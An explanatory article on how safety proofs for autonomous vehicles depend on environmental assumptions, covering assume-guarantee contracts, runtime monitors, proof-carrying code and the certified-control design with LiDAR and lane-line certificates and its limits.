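# Machine-checkable certificates of environmental assumptions for autonomous and learning-based systems

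## What is an environmental assumption, and why does a safety proof depend on it?

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a software agent, chooses its own actions. Engineers who want to know in advance that those actions will be safe can build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings and prove that the model has certain properties, called *guarantees*. These guarantees hold for the running system only if certain statements about the world outside it, called *environmental assumptions*, are true. Researchers have proposed that autonomous systems should carry evidence for these assumptions in a form that a small, separate program can check before or while the system acts.

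A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its *controller*, the part that chooses actions, needs 0.5 s to react to an obstacle, and in that time the car covers 10 m. If the brakes then slow it at 5 m/s², it travels another v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m before it stops, which makes 50 m in all. An engineer can prove from this that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle that is more than 50 m away when the controller starts to react. If the road is wet from rain and allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the braking distance rises to 400/6, about 67 m, and the total to about 77 m. The car is then still moving at about 45 km/h after 50 m. The proof contains no error, but its guarantee no longer holds because it assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s².

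The theorem can't be proved for every possible road, because it is false on a road with no grip. The engineer could assume 3 m/s² instead of 5, but then the car must drive at about 16 m/s to stop within the same 50 m, and the assumption would still fail on ice. The proof therefore needs some assumption about the road. Briand, Isasi Parache and colleagues (2021) note in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* that verification reports spurious failures when assumptions are left out. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), assumptions should be strong enough to guarantee the specification and ideally no stronger, and monitoring them while the system runs should take little computation.

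### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the relation between proof and world into one formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letter m stands for the model, here the equations for stopping distance, and x stands for whatever engineers used offline to build or check it, such as training data or the brake tests that produced the figure of 5 m/s². Ĝ is the abstract guarantee that the modelled car stops within 50 m. The letter w stands for the real car, e for the conditions it meets on the road, and G for the operational guarantee that the real car stops within 50 m in those conditions. The letter u stands for w, e, m and x together, and A is the assumption that connects them. The formula means that if the guarantee is true of the model, and the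 assumption is true of this pairing of model and world, then the guarantee is true of the real system.

When A is false, the proof gives no reason to expect the real car to stop in time, though it may do so anyway, perhaps because it was driving slowly. Critics build on this point when they argue that proofs apply only to models of the world. They doubt that proofs can make AI safe in an *open environment*, one whose relevant objects, events and actors nobody can list in advance.

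Li and colleagues require an assumption to be satisfiable and falsifiable, meaning that it must be true in at least one situation and false in at least one other. This rules out the assumption that the environment will behave reasonably, since no observation could count against it. Their example is the assumption of no *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the data engineers used to train or calibrate a system and the data it encounters in use. A statistical monitor may have a proven bound on its error rate, but the bound holds only if the data seen on the road follow the same distribution as the calibration data. This assumption is falsifiable because a test for distribution shift can show that the two distributions differ.

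Software engineers made a similar distinction long before learned controllers were common. Pamela Zave describes her 1997 paper with Michael Jackson, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, as showing that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". A braking requirement, for example, concerns where the car stops, which depends on the road as well as the software.

### How often engineers state their assumptions

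Li and colleagues also surveyed what researchers assume in practice. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more subject tags, 637 in total, and the percentages that follow are shares of those tags.

Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the total, with 35.5% for the choice of mathematical abstraction, 14.3% for the validity of the model, and about 4% for tags specific to neural networks. External constraints accounted for 19.0%, but more than half of that concerned fixed tools such as simulators and risk maps, and only 7.1% concerned the environment and other agents in it. Physical assumptions, such as starting states and the limits of brakes and motors, accounted for 18.7%. Sensing and *perception* (the part that turns sensor readings into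 statements about the surroundings) together accounted for 8.5%.

The 7.1% figure probably understates how much the guarantees in these papers depend on the environment. A coder could classify "the road allows 5 m/s²" as an assumption about environment, physical dynamics or model validity, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction tag may have absorbed assumptions that belonged elsewhere. The low figure for perception is harder to explain by classification. A proof that a car can brake in time is of little use if the car does not detect the obstacle, yet assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety, the most common kind of guarantee in the survey, than for feasibility or performance.

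The surveyors then tried to write each assumption in formal notation and recorded which ingredients they needed. Of the 2,299 ingredients they counted, only 3.0% came from temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", and 14.1% came from probability and statistics. Most of the rest were ordinary algebra and logic, of the kind needed to write "deceleration is at least 5 m/s²". So a lack of suitable notation does not seem to be why researchers state their assumptions imprecisely. The 3.0% figure may understate how often assumptions involve time, because authors can easily leave the time condition out. For example, "deceleration is at least 5 m/s²" means that this holds at every moment until the car stops.

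Li and colleagues conclude that papers rarely state their assumptions in a precise, testable form. They single out one exception, a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay on control with missing measurements, which includes a condition of the form "in every window of m measurements, at most k are missing". A program can check this by counting. The survey's tag counts alone do not prove the general conclusion, because the tags record only what each assumption is about, and the surveyors wrote the formal versions themselves. The survey also covers only papers, not deployed products, and page limits may explain some omissions. It does show that readers will often have to reconstruct the conditions under which a published guarantee applies.

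### Contracts, operating conditions and monitors

Engineers who write assumptions formally often use an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair of statements about one component. If the component's surroundings satisfy the first statement, the component ensures the second. For example, a braking controller's contract might guarantee that the car stops before an obstacle, assuming that perception reports every obstacle at least 50 m ahead and the road allows a deceleration of 5 m/s². Contracts let engineers verify a system in pieces. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the rule for combining the results in symbols. ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ means that component M₁ meets property P whenever A holds, and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ means that component M₂ ensures A under all conditions. If both are true, the combined system meets P.

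The rule works well when both components are ordinary software. In the system that paper treats, M₂ contains a neural network that interprets sensor data. A formal check of ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ is infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody has a good mathematical model of the sensor and of random conditions in the environment. The assumption A is still useful because a program called a *monitor* can check the network's outputs against it during operation. A monitor observes a running system and reports or blocks behaviour that breaks a stated condition.

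Monitors can also connect a proof to software that nobody has proved correct. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves guarantees for an abstract model of a controller in Autoware, a software package for self-driving vehicles, and then monitors the real program. If a stretch of driving satisfies all the monitor's constraints, the guarantee proved for the model should apply to it, and the vehicle should come close to its target waypoint. The experiment also examined how much tolerance the constraints need for Autoware's actual behaviour to satisfy them.

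A manufacturer's *operational design domain* states the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work. An example is "dry motorways, up to 72 km/h". The domain describes the surroundings more coarsely than a proof's assumptions do, and it overlaps with them but does not replace them. If oil spills on a dry motorway, the car is still inside the domain, but the assumption of 5 m/s² no longer holds.

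### Why checking can be easier than finding

A *certificate* is a data object that accompanies an action or claim and contains evidence for it. A *checker* is a small program that accepts or rejects the certificate. Unlike a monitor, which gathers its own observations, a checker doesn't have to find the evidence itself. The idea goes back to work on operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a method called proof-carrying code, which lets a kernel, the core of an operating system, safely run code from a source it has no reason to trust.

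The main example was the packet filter, a short routine that checks each incoming network packet and determines whether to deliver it to an application. The procedure has four steps.

1. The kernel publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, write only to the scratch area, jump only forwards, and must leave reserved registers alone.
2. The filter's author runs a tool that converts the code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, no instruction in the filter can break the policy.
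3. A theorem prover searches for a proof of the formula, and the author attaches the proof to the code.
4. The kernel computes the formula again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof establishes that formula.

Because of the recomputation in the last step, the kernel does not need to trust the sender. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the kernel rejects the package unless the two still match, in which case the code is still safe. A digital signature gives weaker assurance because it only establishes where the code came from, and a sender can sign an unsafe program.

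Necula and Lee's theorem prover, "admittedly a toy" in their words, found each proof in about 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help. Their checker, about five pages of C code, was thousands of times faster, taking between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds for the four filters they tested. Checking is generally faster because a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, while a prover must search among a huge number of possible steps, and no algorithm succeeds every time for formulas of this kind. This advantage depends on short proofs, and Necula and Lee warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program. They also had to write part of the argument by hand for code with loops.

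This division of labour is attractive for learned controllers. If a checker examines a certificate for every action a neural network proposes, nobody has to understand or trust the network.

Even a packet filter has an environmental assumption. Its safety proof applies only if the kernel calls the filter with valid memory addresses, a packet of at least 64 bytes, and a scratch area that does not overlap the packet. But the kernel is the filter's environment, so its programmers can make the assumption true by writing the kernel correctly, whereas a car's designers cannot make the road meet their assumptions.

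### What remains to be trusted

A system's *trusted base* is all the parts that must work correctly for its safety claim to hold. It includes the checker, the compiler, the hardware and the written specification, and in a car, usually some sensors. Failures in verified software tend to come from the trusted base. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. More than eight months of searching turned up 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

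One of those bugs, in a verified data store called Chapar, resembles the wet-road case. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old, and a lost one could leave a server permanently out of date.

Checkers need scrutiny too. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that Lean, a widely used tool for machine-checked mathematics, would accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean's core checker was sound, but the proof used an option that settles a question by running compiled code. In one odd case, that code gave a different answer from the logical definition. Using the option added the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean's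 list of the proof's axioms showed this.

### Three claims that a certificate may support

Suppose the car's controller proposes to keep driving at 20 m/s and attaches a certificate. The certificate might show that the action is safe *if the assumptions are true*. With a clear gap of more than 50 m, a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² and a reaction time of at most 0.5 s, the car can always stop in time. A checker can verify this conditional claim by arithmetic alone, and rain does not change the result.

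The certificate might also support the claim that *the assumptions hold now*. Evidence that the next 50 m are clear or that the tyres have grip has to come from measurement, since logic alone can't establish either, so someone must trust an instrument. Working out what a car would need to carry sensor-based proof of a clear road is a separate problem. A checker can confirm that a reading is recent and above the required value, but whether the reading is correct depends on the sensor.

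The claim that the assumptions will keep holding is a prediction. From 20 m/s the car needs 4.5 seconds to stop, and a measurement taken at the start can't establish that the assumptions will hold for the remaining time unless the engineer also assumes a limit on how fast conditions can change. For example, the engineer might assume that no pedestrian runs faster than a certain speed, or that the grip does not drop within the next 50 m. Each such limit is another environmental assumption and needs its own evidence.

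Where a condition can be measured, measuring it repeatedly reduces the reliance on prediction. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists contract assumptions and operational-domain conditions among the things a monitor may be able to observe, but cautions that not every verified property is directly monitorable. The monitor must also detect a problem early enough for the system to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify, for each monitored condition, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold that marks a loss of validity, the required response and its deadline. The response is usually a *fallback*, a simpler action or controller that takes over when a check fails. If the car has already closed to 50 m when its monitor reports that the road allows only 3 m/s² of braking, full braking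 is the only fallback left, and it needs 27 m more than the car has.

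## How can a car carry proof that the road ahead is clear?

The car from the braking example needs 50 m of clear road, and it can learn whether the road is clear only from its sensors. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gave the fullest early account of how a car could turn sensor readings into a certificate. In its design, a small program sits between the controller and the brakes and motors. The controller sends this program every proposed action, along with sensor readings chosen to show that the action is safe and, where needed, a statement of what those readings mean. The program either passes the action on or blocks it. The paper calls the program a monitor, but it is really a checker, because it makes no observations of its own. The sensor signs each reading, so the controller can choose among readings but cannot invent them.

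### The case against a monitor with its own perception

The design responds to how much work it takes to establish safety in other ways. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Any change to the code would invalidate those statistics. Proof also takes a lot of work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, took 25 to 30 person-years, so it makes sense to keep the trusted base small.

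One established way to do this, the Simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simple, carefully verified one. The simple controller takes over before the system leaves the set of states from which it can still recover. The Boeing 777 similarly has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. But both controllers in a Simplex system rely on the same perception, so perception stays in the trusted base. In a car, perception is the part most likely to fail. It usually contains large neural networks, and nobody has a precise specification to verify them against.

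The obvious remedy is to give the monitor a simpler perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues found this attractive at first and then rejected it. They want a monitor to have three properties:

- It is *verifiable* if it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It is *tolerant* if it intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk.
- It is *sensitive* if it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions, which means preventing collisions and not just softening them.

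A monitor should be sensitive, meaning it intervenes when the car is in danger, and tolerant, meaning it doesn't intervene needlessly. It is easy to achieve only one of these, by never letting the car move or by never intervening. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor needs sophisticated perception to achieve both, and that nobody can verify a monitor that complex.

For example, when it snows, LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, picks up reflections from snowflakes as well as from solid objects. A simple monitor might brake when at least 10% of the beams come back from too close, but it would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10%. If engineers lower the threshold to catch the motorcycle, snow on an empty road can trigger the brakes. An algorithm that tells snow from motorcycles would solve the problem, but it would also make the monitor harder to verify.

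In certified control, the untrusted controller runs the algorithm that looks for lidar beams that passed between the snowflakes and travelled far enough. The checker only has to confirm that these beams cover the lane. If the controller chooses badly, the checker should reject the certificate, so the mistake leads to an unnecessary intervention rather than a collision.

### What the LiDAR certificate contains

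LiDAR suits this purpose because a single reading already has a physical meaning. If a beam comes back from an object 60 m away, nothing solid blocked its path for the first 60 m. If enough of these clear paths run close enough together, no obstacle above a certain size can fit between them.

The table lists the certificate's fields, with values for the car at 20 m/s. To keep the example small, the certificate covers only a band from 0.30 m to 0.90 m above the road.

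| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum forward distance | No point may be closer than this; it equals the stopping distance | 50 m |
| Left and right lane edges | The width that the points must span | 1.8 m either side of the centre |
| Top and bottom | The height that the points must span | 0.90 m and 0.30 m |
| Maximum horizontal gap | The largest allowed gap between neighbouring points in a row | 0.65 m |
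| Maximum row spacing | The largest allowed height difference between neighbouring rows | 0.30 m |
| Maximum row deviation | How far a point may lie above or below the height of its row | 0.05 m |
| Row heights | One nominal height for each row | 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 m |
| Rows | The LiDAR points, from left to right | Three rows of eight points |

The limits must come from the trusted base, not from the untrusted controller. The published checker takes them as inputs and never compares them with fixed values, so a controller that could set the maximum gap to 100 m could hide a lorry. *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020), the master's thesis behind the LiDAR work, describes a version with the lane size and minimum distance written into the program. Locating the lane is a separate task, for which the team designed a camera certificate.

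The minimum distance also depends on the road's grip, but the certificate contains no evidence about grip. On the wet road, where the car needs 77 m to stop, the same LiDAR points could pass every check and the car could still hit something 60 m away.

### The checks on a small example

LiDAR points lie at different distances, so the checker first projects them onto an imaginary upright plane at the stopping distance. To find where each beam crossed the plane, it multiplies the point's sideways and vertical positions, measured from the sensor, by the stopping distance divided by the point's forward distance. If the stopping distance is 50 m, a point 60 m ahead and 1.2 m to the right lands on the plane 1.2 × 50/60 = 1.0 m to the right.

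Suppose all 24 points come from objects between 52 m and 70 m away, and each lies within 0.05 m of its row's height. Their sideways positions on the plane, in metres from the centre of the lane, are as follows.

| Row height | Positions of the points | Widest gap | Widest gap without the branch points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m | −1.9, −1.3, −0.8, −0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.4, 1.9 | 0.6 m | 1.7 m |
| 0.60 m | −1.8, −1.2, −0.7, −0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.8 | 0.6 m | 1.7 m |
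| 0.30 m | −1.9, −1.4, −0.8, −0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 1.4, 1.9 | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |

The *distance* check passes because every point is at least 50 m ahead. The *spread* check passes because each row extends at least from the left edge to the right edge, and the row heights run from the top of the band to the bottom. The *density* check passes because no gap exceeds 0.65 m, the rows are 0.30 m apart, and no point is too far from its row.

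Suppose a leafy branch half a metre wide is in the middle of the lane 30 m ahead. From the sensor, it covers about 0.83 m of the plane at 50 m and blocks the two middle beams in each row. The controller misclassifies these six reflections as snow and drops them. The remaining points still pass the distance and spread checks, but the widest gaps grow to between 1.6 m and 1.7 m, so the density check fails and the checker rejects the certificate. If the controller had kept the six points, the distance check would have failed because they are only 30 m away.

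A real scan contains thousands of points per row, so when a snowflake blocks one beam, the controller can use a neighbouring one. Because the controller can choose its points, however, the certificate cannot rule out obstacles below a certain size. A branch 0.3 m wide at 30 m covers 0.5 m of the plane, and a controller with a full scan could choose points on either side of it without exceeding the 0.65 m limit.

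### Why the checks exclude an obstacle, and where the proof slips

The safety argument depends on a *line segment lemma*. Suppose a row of points lies on a line between a left and a right edge. If the first point is within a distance δ of the left edge, each point is within δ of the next, and the last is within δ of the right edge, then any segment longer than δ between the two edges contains at least one of the points.

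We can see why by walking along the row from the first point in steps of at most δ. If the first point is past the segment's start, it is less than δ past it, because the point is at most δ from the left edge and the segment starts to the right of that edge. The point therefore lies inside the segment. If the first point is to the left of the segment, some later step must cross the segment's start, because the last point lies beyond that start. That step is too short to clear the whole segment, so it ends inside.

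Jackson and colleagues also searched for counterexamples to the lemma using Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. They tried every number of points from 3 to 99 and found no counterexample. The proof by hand has no such upper limit. Both the search and the proof concern points along a single line. The lemma differs slightly from the actual check, which requires the end points to be at or beyond the lane edges but doesn't limit how far beyond. The walking argument works for that case too.

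An obstacle has height as well as width, so the lemma has to be extended from one row to several. Jackson and colleagues do this in a few sentences of prose, concluding that a valid certificate excludes any obstacle wider than the maximum horizontal gap and taller than the row spacing plus one row deviation. In the example, the height bound would be 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 m.

That bound is too small because neighbouring rows can deviate in opposite directions. If the points in the 0.60 m row all lie at 0.65 m and those in the 0.30 m row at 0.25 m, the gap between the rows is 0.40 m. An obstacle 0.38 m tall and 0.7 m wide can then fit in the gap, just short of the 50 m plane, and the certificate still passes. The correct bound is the row spacing plus two deviations, or 0.40 m here. An obstacle taller than this must extend at least 0.05 m above and below some row's nominal height, so if it is also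 wider than the horizontal limit, it must contain a point from that row.

The specification printed in the paper's appendix has a more serious gap, because it never requires the number of rows to match the number of row heights. A certificate could list the top and bottom of the lane as its row heights and contain no rows. It would pass the spread check on heights and every check on individual points, since there would be no points to check. Signatures wouldn't help either, since there would be no readings to authenticate. One extra line of code comparing the two lengths would close the gap.

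Both errors are in the step from the specification to the claim about the road, which no tool checked. The code does meet its specification, as the team proved by hand, but both omit the comparison. The lemma that Z3 examined is true. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in verified distributed systems. Here the unchecked step is ordinary geometry, so a machine could have checked it too.

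### The space that the beams cover

The beams all start at the sensor and fan out until they cover the full lane at the stopping distance, so they fill a pyramid and miss the sides of the lane closer to the car. With a lane 3.6 m wide and a stopping distance of 50 m, the certificate covers only 1.8 m of width at 25 m, and 0.72 m at 10 m, which is narrower than the car. A pedestrian 10 m ahead and 0.8 m to the right of the centre is in the car's path but outside the pyramid.

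If the pedestrian had been standing there all along, certificates would have failed when the car was farther away, since the pyramid is wider at that distance. But someone who steps out from between parked cars might never enter the pyramid. To cover this case, the checker would need a separate spread condition for the space close to the car.

The certificate also requires the beams to hit something. Suppose a sensor with a range of 75 m is mounted 2.2 m above a flat, empty road. A beam that crosses the 50 m plane at a height of about 0.73 m reaches the ground at 75 m. Any higher beam hits nothing within range and produces no reading. The controller then has no evidence that the upper part of the lane is clear, so the checker would stop the car even though the road is empty.

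Treating a missing reading as clear space is risky because very dark or transparent objects may also return no signal. The strict rule, which doesn't count missing readings as clear, is safer because such an object leaves a gap, so the checker rejects the certificate. A mirror is more dangerous because it can redirect a beam to something farther away, producing a reading that looks like a long clear path. Richmond excludes attacks with reflective surfaces from her security analysis.

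### Tests on a model car

The team built the system on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a LiDAR that scans in 16 rows. The controller's snow filter counted each point's neighbours and discarded isolated points as snow.

In one experiment, the researchers dropped confetti-like paper in front of the car. The controller filtered out the paper, and the checker accepted the certificate when there was enough space ahead. By the definitions above, this is evidence of tolerance. In the other experiment, they changed the filter so that it also wrongly discarded thin obstacles, using plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The checker rejected the certificate because the gap in it was too wide, which is evidence of sensitivity. The 2021 paper swaps the two labels when it discusses these results. Richmond's thesis, which uses "honest" for tolerant and "sound" for sensitive, labels them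 correctly.

Richmond describes the experiments as two data points on either side of the boundary between acceptance and rejection. They show that the mechanism works, but they don't give an error rate for real snow at road speed. The car also ran without signed readings, which the team tested separately.

The choice of maximum gap matters more at full scale. An earlier version of the paper, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues and also titled *Certified Control*, gives one possible setting, which excludes obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At 96 m, this setting rules out a car but not a motorcycle, which the simple monitor in the snow example would also miss. A smaller gap would catch the motorcycle, but heavy snow could then more easily leave the controller without enough usable points, so engineers using certified control still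 have to trade sensitivity against tolerance of snow.

The code sizes are the paper's main evidence that the trusted base shrinks. The checker has 32 lines, and the controller's side has 2,162. An earlier checker had 82 lines because it also sorted the points and worked out the row heights. Moving both jobs to the controller made the proof of the checker nearly trivial.

The ratio depends heavily on which code one counts. Of the 2,162 lines, 739 belong to a library for finding neighbouring points and 1,325 to NumPy, a general numerical library. Only the remaining 98 generate the certificate, and they are about three times the length of the checker. A production car's controller would be much larger than this one, though, and its size would not affect the checker.

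### Limits that the designers acknowledge

A valid certificate rules out only obstacles that are at least a certain width and height. A tall, thin pole can stand between two points in a row, and a slanting one can pass between points in several rows. Thin horizontal objects are even harder to detect because the sensor's rows are fixed and far apart. Chow and colleagues give the example of a parking barrier, whose arm could lie between two rows and not appear in the scan.

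The checker can't determine what an obstacle is made of. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same hole in the certificate, so the car would brake for both. Richmond adds that a shower of small stones may look like snow. Comparing successive scans might distinguish these cases, since a bag flutters and a rock falls fast, but the checker evaluates each scan separately. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could combine evidence across scans.

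A buggy controller can also fail to produce a good certificate when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is more problematic where stopping is risky.

More basically, the controller must output the reasons for its decision. Some driving systems use a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, with no intermediate statement such as "the lane is clear for 50 m". Such a network may drive well but provides nothing to put in a certificate. Even if a controller works in steps, its conclusions may be almost as hard to check as to find, in which case a certificate saves the checker little work.

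### Whether the checker needs the controller's help

Jackson and colleagues argue from examples and write only that the three properties "seem" incompatible in an ordinary monitor. Richmond's measurements weaken the main example. On one saved scan, her checker took 0.6 ms when the controller picked out a minimal set of about 70 points, and 3.3 ms when it passed on almost the entire scan of more than 25,000 points. Both checks gave the same verdict, and both were fast enough, since the sensor produces a scan every 50 ms.

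Her version of the checker ignored points closer than the stopping distance. A monitor connected directly to the LiDAR could do the same, then check the spread and density of the remaining points. This would remove snowflakes close to the car without a snow filter. The controller can't do better by choosing among the remaining points, because adding a distant point to a row never widens a gap. The monitor would have to arrange the points into rows, as the 82-line version largely did. For this certificate, an ordinary monitor could be about as tolerant and sensitive as certified control and still be small enough to verify. The approach works because it requires positive evidence that the lane is clear, whether the controller or the monitor collects it.

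A separate line of research has built a monitor with its own perception. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) list four fatal crashes in which the car's software failed to detect an obstacle or disregarded it. They argue that a monitor can be much simpler than ordinary perception because, to avoid a collision, it has to detect which parts of the road are occupied, but not whether a lorry or a pedestrian occupies them. They can therefore use an older LiDAR algorithm whose behaviour they can analyse mathematically. It separates ground from obstacles by looking for sudden changes in slope.

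Their follow-up, *Perception Simplex* (2022), compares that algorithm's output with the main system's and brakes if the main system misses something the car might hit. The analysis depends on three stated conditions. Every beam that meets a solid object within range must return a measurable signal, the obstacle must be wide enough for beams to hit it, and at least one beam must reach the ground in front of it. If these hold and the car stays below a calculated speed, the monitor prevents collisions with stationary obstacles above a chosen height. For the simulated car, that speed was 17.7 m/s, a little below the 20 m/s in the braking example.

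The team tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's driverless cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and the algorithm matched 7,402 of them automatically. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two, and concluded that it had missed none. They also ran simulations in which they hid obstacles from the main system. Below the calculated speed, the outcomes were identical to those of a car that braked from the first moment.

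This monitor is verifiable and, in clear weather, sensitive. Its tolerance remains unproved because the mathematical model leaves out the parts of the algorithm that reduce false alarms. Rain, fog and dust can break the first condition. The team's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The safe speed falls with the range, so the car would have to drive very slowly in fog. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies a similar LiDAR-based safety layer to aircraft. While the landing spot is out of range, this layer treats every reading it receives as an obstacle.

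*Perception Simplex* achieves only two of the three properties, and only in good weather, so it doesn't refute the claim that an ordinary monitor must give up one of them. But the snow example doesn't establish the claim either, because a short rule about distance can replace the snow filter. The case for certified control is stronger where no such rule exists, as with camera images. A single LiDAR point shows that one line was clear, but a single pixel shows almost nothing by itself, and finding the lane in an image takes complex software of the kind the trusted base is meant to exclude.

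## Can camera images support a certificate, and how does the checker know they are genuine?

A LiDAR return shows that the line from the sensor to the reflecting surface was clear, but a white pixel shows only that light reached the camera from a certain direction. The pixel alone isn't enough to tell whether the light came from lane paint, a patch of snow or the sun's reflection on a crash barrier.

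Cars still need cameras, because lane markings, signs and traffic lights are hard to identify without them. But Jackson and colleagues consider a camera certificate inherently less trustworthy than their LiDAR certificate for a clear road. A painted line marks the edge of a lane only because drivers and road authorities treat it as one, unlike a rock, which physically blocks the road.

### The lane-line certificate

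Their camera certificate supports the claim that the controller has located the lane correctly. It contains four items:

- the camera image in which the controller found the lane lines
- two curves, one for each line, which give the line's sideways position at each distance ahead, as seen from above (each is a polynomial of second degree)
- a matrix that converts positions in this bird's-eye view into positions in the image
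- brightness thresholds for picking out the markings

The checker applies a *geometric test* to the curves and a *conformance test* that compares them with the image. The certificate must pass both.

The geometric test requires the lines to be parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (about 3.7 m) on an American freeway. The checker measures the lane's width at many points, each time at right angles to the left line. On a bend where the road heads 20° away from the car's direction, measuring straight across the car's path would make a 3.7 m lane look 3.9 m wide. The width must stay roughly constant along the lane, and its average must be close to the expected value.

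A controller could pass this test by inventing two perfect lines, so the conformance test checks in four steps whether the lines are in the image.

1. The checker reduces the image to the pixels that are either very bright or on a sharp edge between light and dark.
2. It uses the matrix to draw the two proposed lines as the camera would see them.
3. For each line it builds a filter, a pattern of weights with positive values along the line and negative values beside it. The part nearest the car gets the most weight, because errors there matter most.
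4. It slides each filter across its half of the image and computes a matching score at every position. The best score must exceed a threshold, and it must occur where the controller said the line was.

The filter needs negative weights to tell a thin line from a wide bright patch. Suppose it applies the weights −1, 2 and −1 along a row of pixels, where a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. A marking one pixel wide scores 2. A bright patch three pixels wide scores 2 − 1 = 1 at its edges and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 in the middle. With a threshold of 1.5, the marking passes and the patch fails, so sunlit concrete does not count as a lane line.

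The matrix is a weak point in this design. An earlier version of the checker used a fixed matrix, which coped poorly with bends and changes in camera angle, so the team let the controller supply it. But such a matrix can map any four points to any other four, provided no three points in either set lie on one line. A faulty or malicious controller could therefore take two straight marks that converge on the road, such as a lane line and a diagonal seam in the tarmac, and pass both tests by choosing a matrix that makes them parallel and 12 feet apart. To prevent this, the trusted base would have to limit the matrix to values that fit how the camera is mounted.

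### Results on recorded drives

The team tested the checker on recordings from a car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that finds lane lines with a neural network. The recordings covered motorways and ordinary streets, and included difficult light such as a rainy night. In several cases the checker detected that openpilot had misplaced the lines. Some of these errors were hard to see in the camera image but obvious from above, where the lines did not form a plausible lane. Openpilot corrected each error within a few seconds, but a car at 20 m/s travels 60 m in three seconds.

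Each certificate was about 45 KB, most of it the image. A check took 0.18 s on average on a laptop, during which the car would travel 3.6 m. Jackson and colleagues call this too slow for a production car but within a factor of ten of what it would need. They also tried the checker on their model car, with coloured tape for lane lines. Extra strips of tape in the wrong places misled the car's simple lane detector, and the checker rejected the resulting certificates every time. They report no error rate for either experiment and describe the tests as not exhaustive.

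The checker also rejected some certificates because the evidence was poor. At traffic lights, queues of cars hid the markings. In another recording, the right-hand line was so faded that its matching score fell below the threshold. The team had intended the controller to adapt the brightness thresholds to each scene, but they used constants because the recordings did not include suitable values. Better thresholds might have allowed the checker to accept the faded line, though they might also lead it to accept a crack in the road as paint.

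Jackson and colleagues argue that the certificate exposes the problem of bad markings rather than creating it. Designers who are willing to rely on faint lines can lower the requirements, and the certificate then records that they accepted more risk. Otherwise, driverless cars may need better-painted roads. The team's idea of combining evidence across scans would also help with lines that other vehicles occasionally hide.

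The image checker is also much longer than the LiDAR checker, at 325 lines of code compared with 32. The model car's lane-finding program was only about three times as long as the image checker, at 1,072 lines. The difference in size is much larger for a neural network such as openpilot's. However, the team had not formally verified the image checker.

### Adding LiDAR to the image

Bright bands of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like lane lines, and this kind of error has nearly caused accidents. Drivers have filmed Teslas swerving towards such barriers, presumably for this reason. The team confirmed that the geometric test rejected the false lines in one image from such a video. However, both tests could pass if a reflection on a barrier, rather than on the ground, happened to run parallel to the real line at the right distance.

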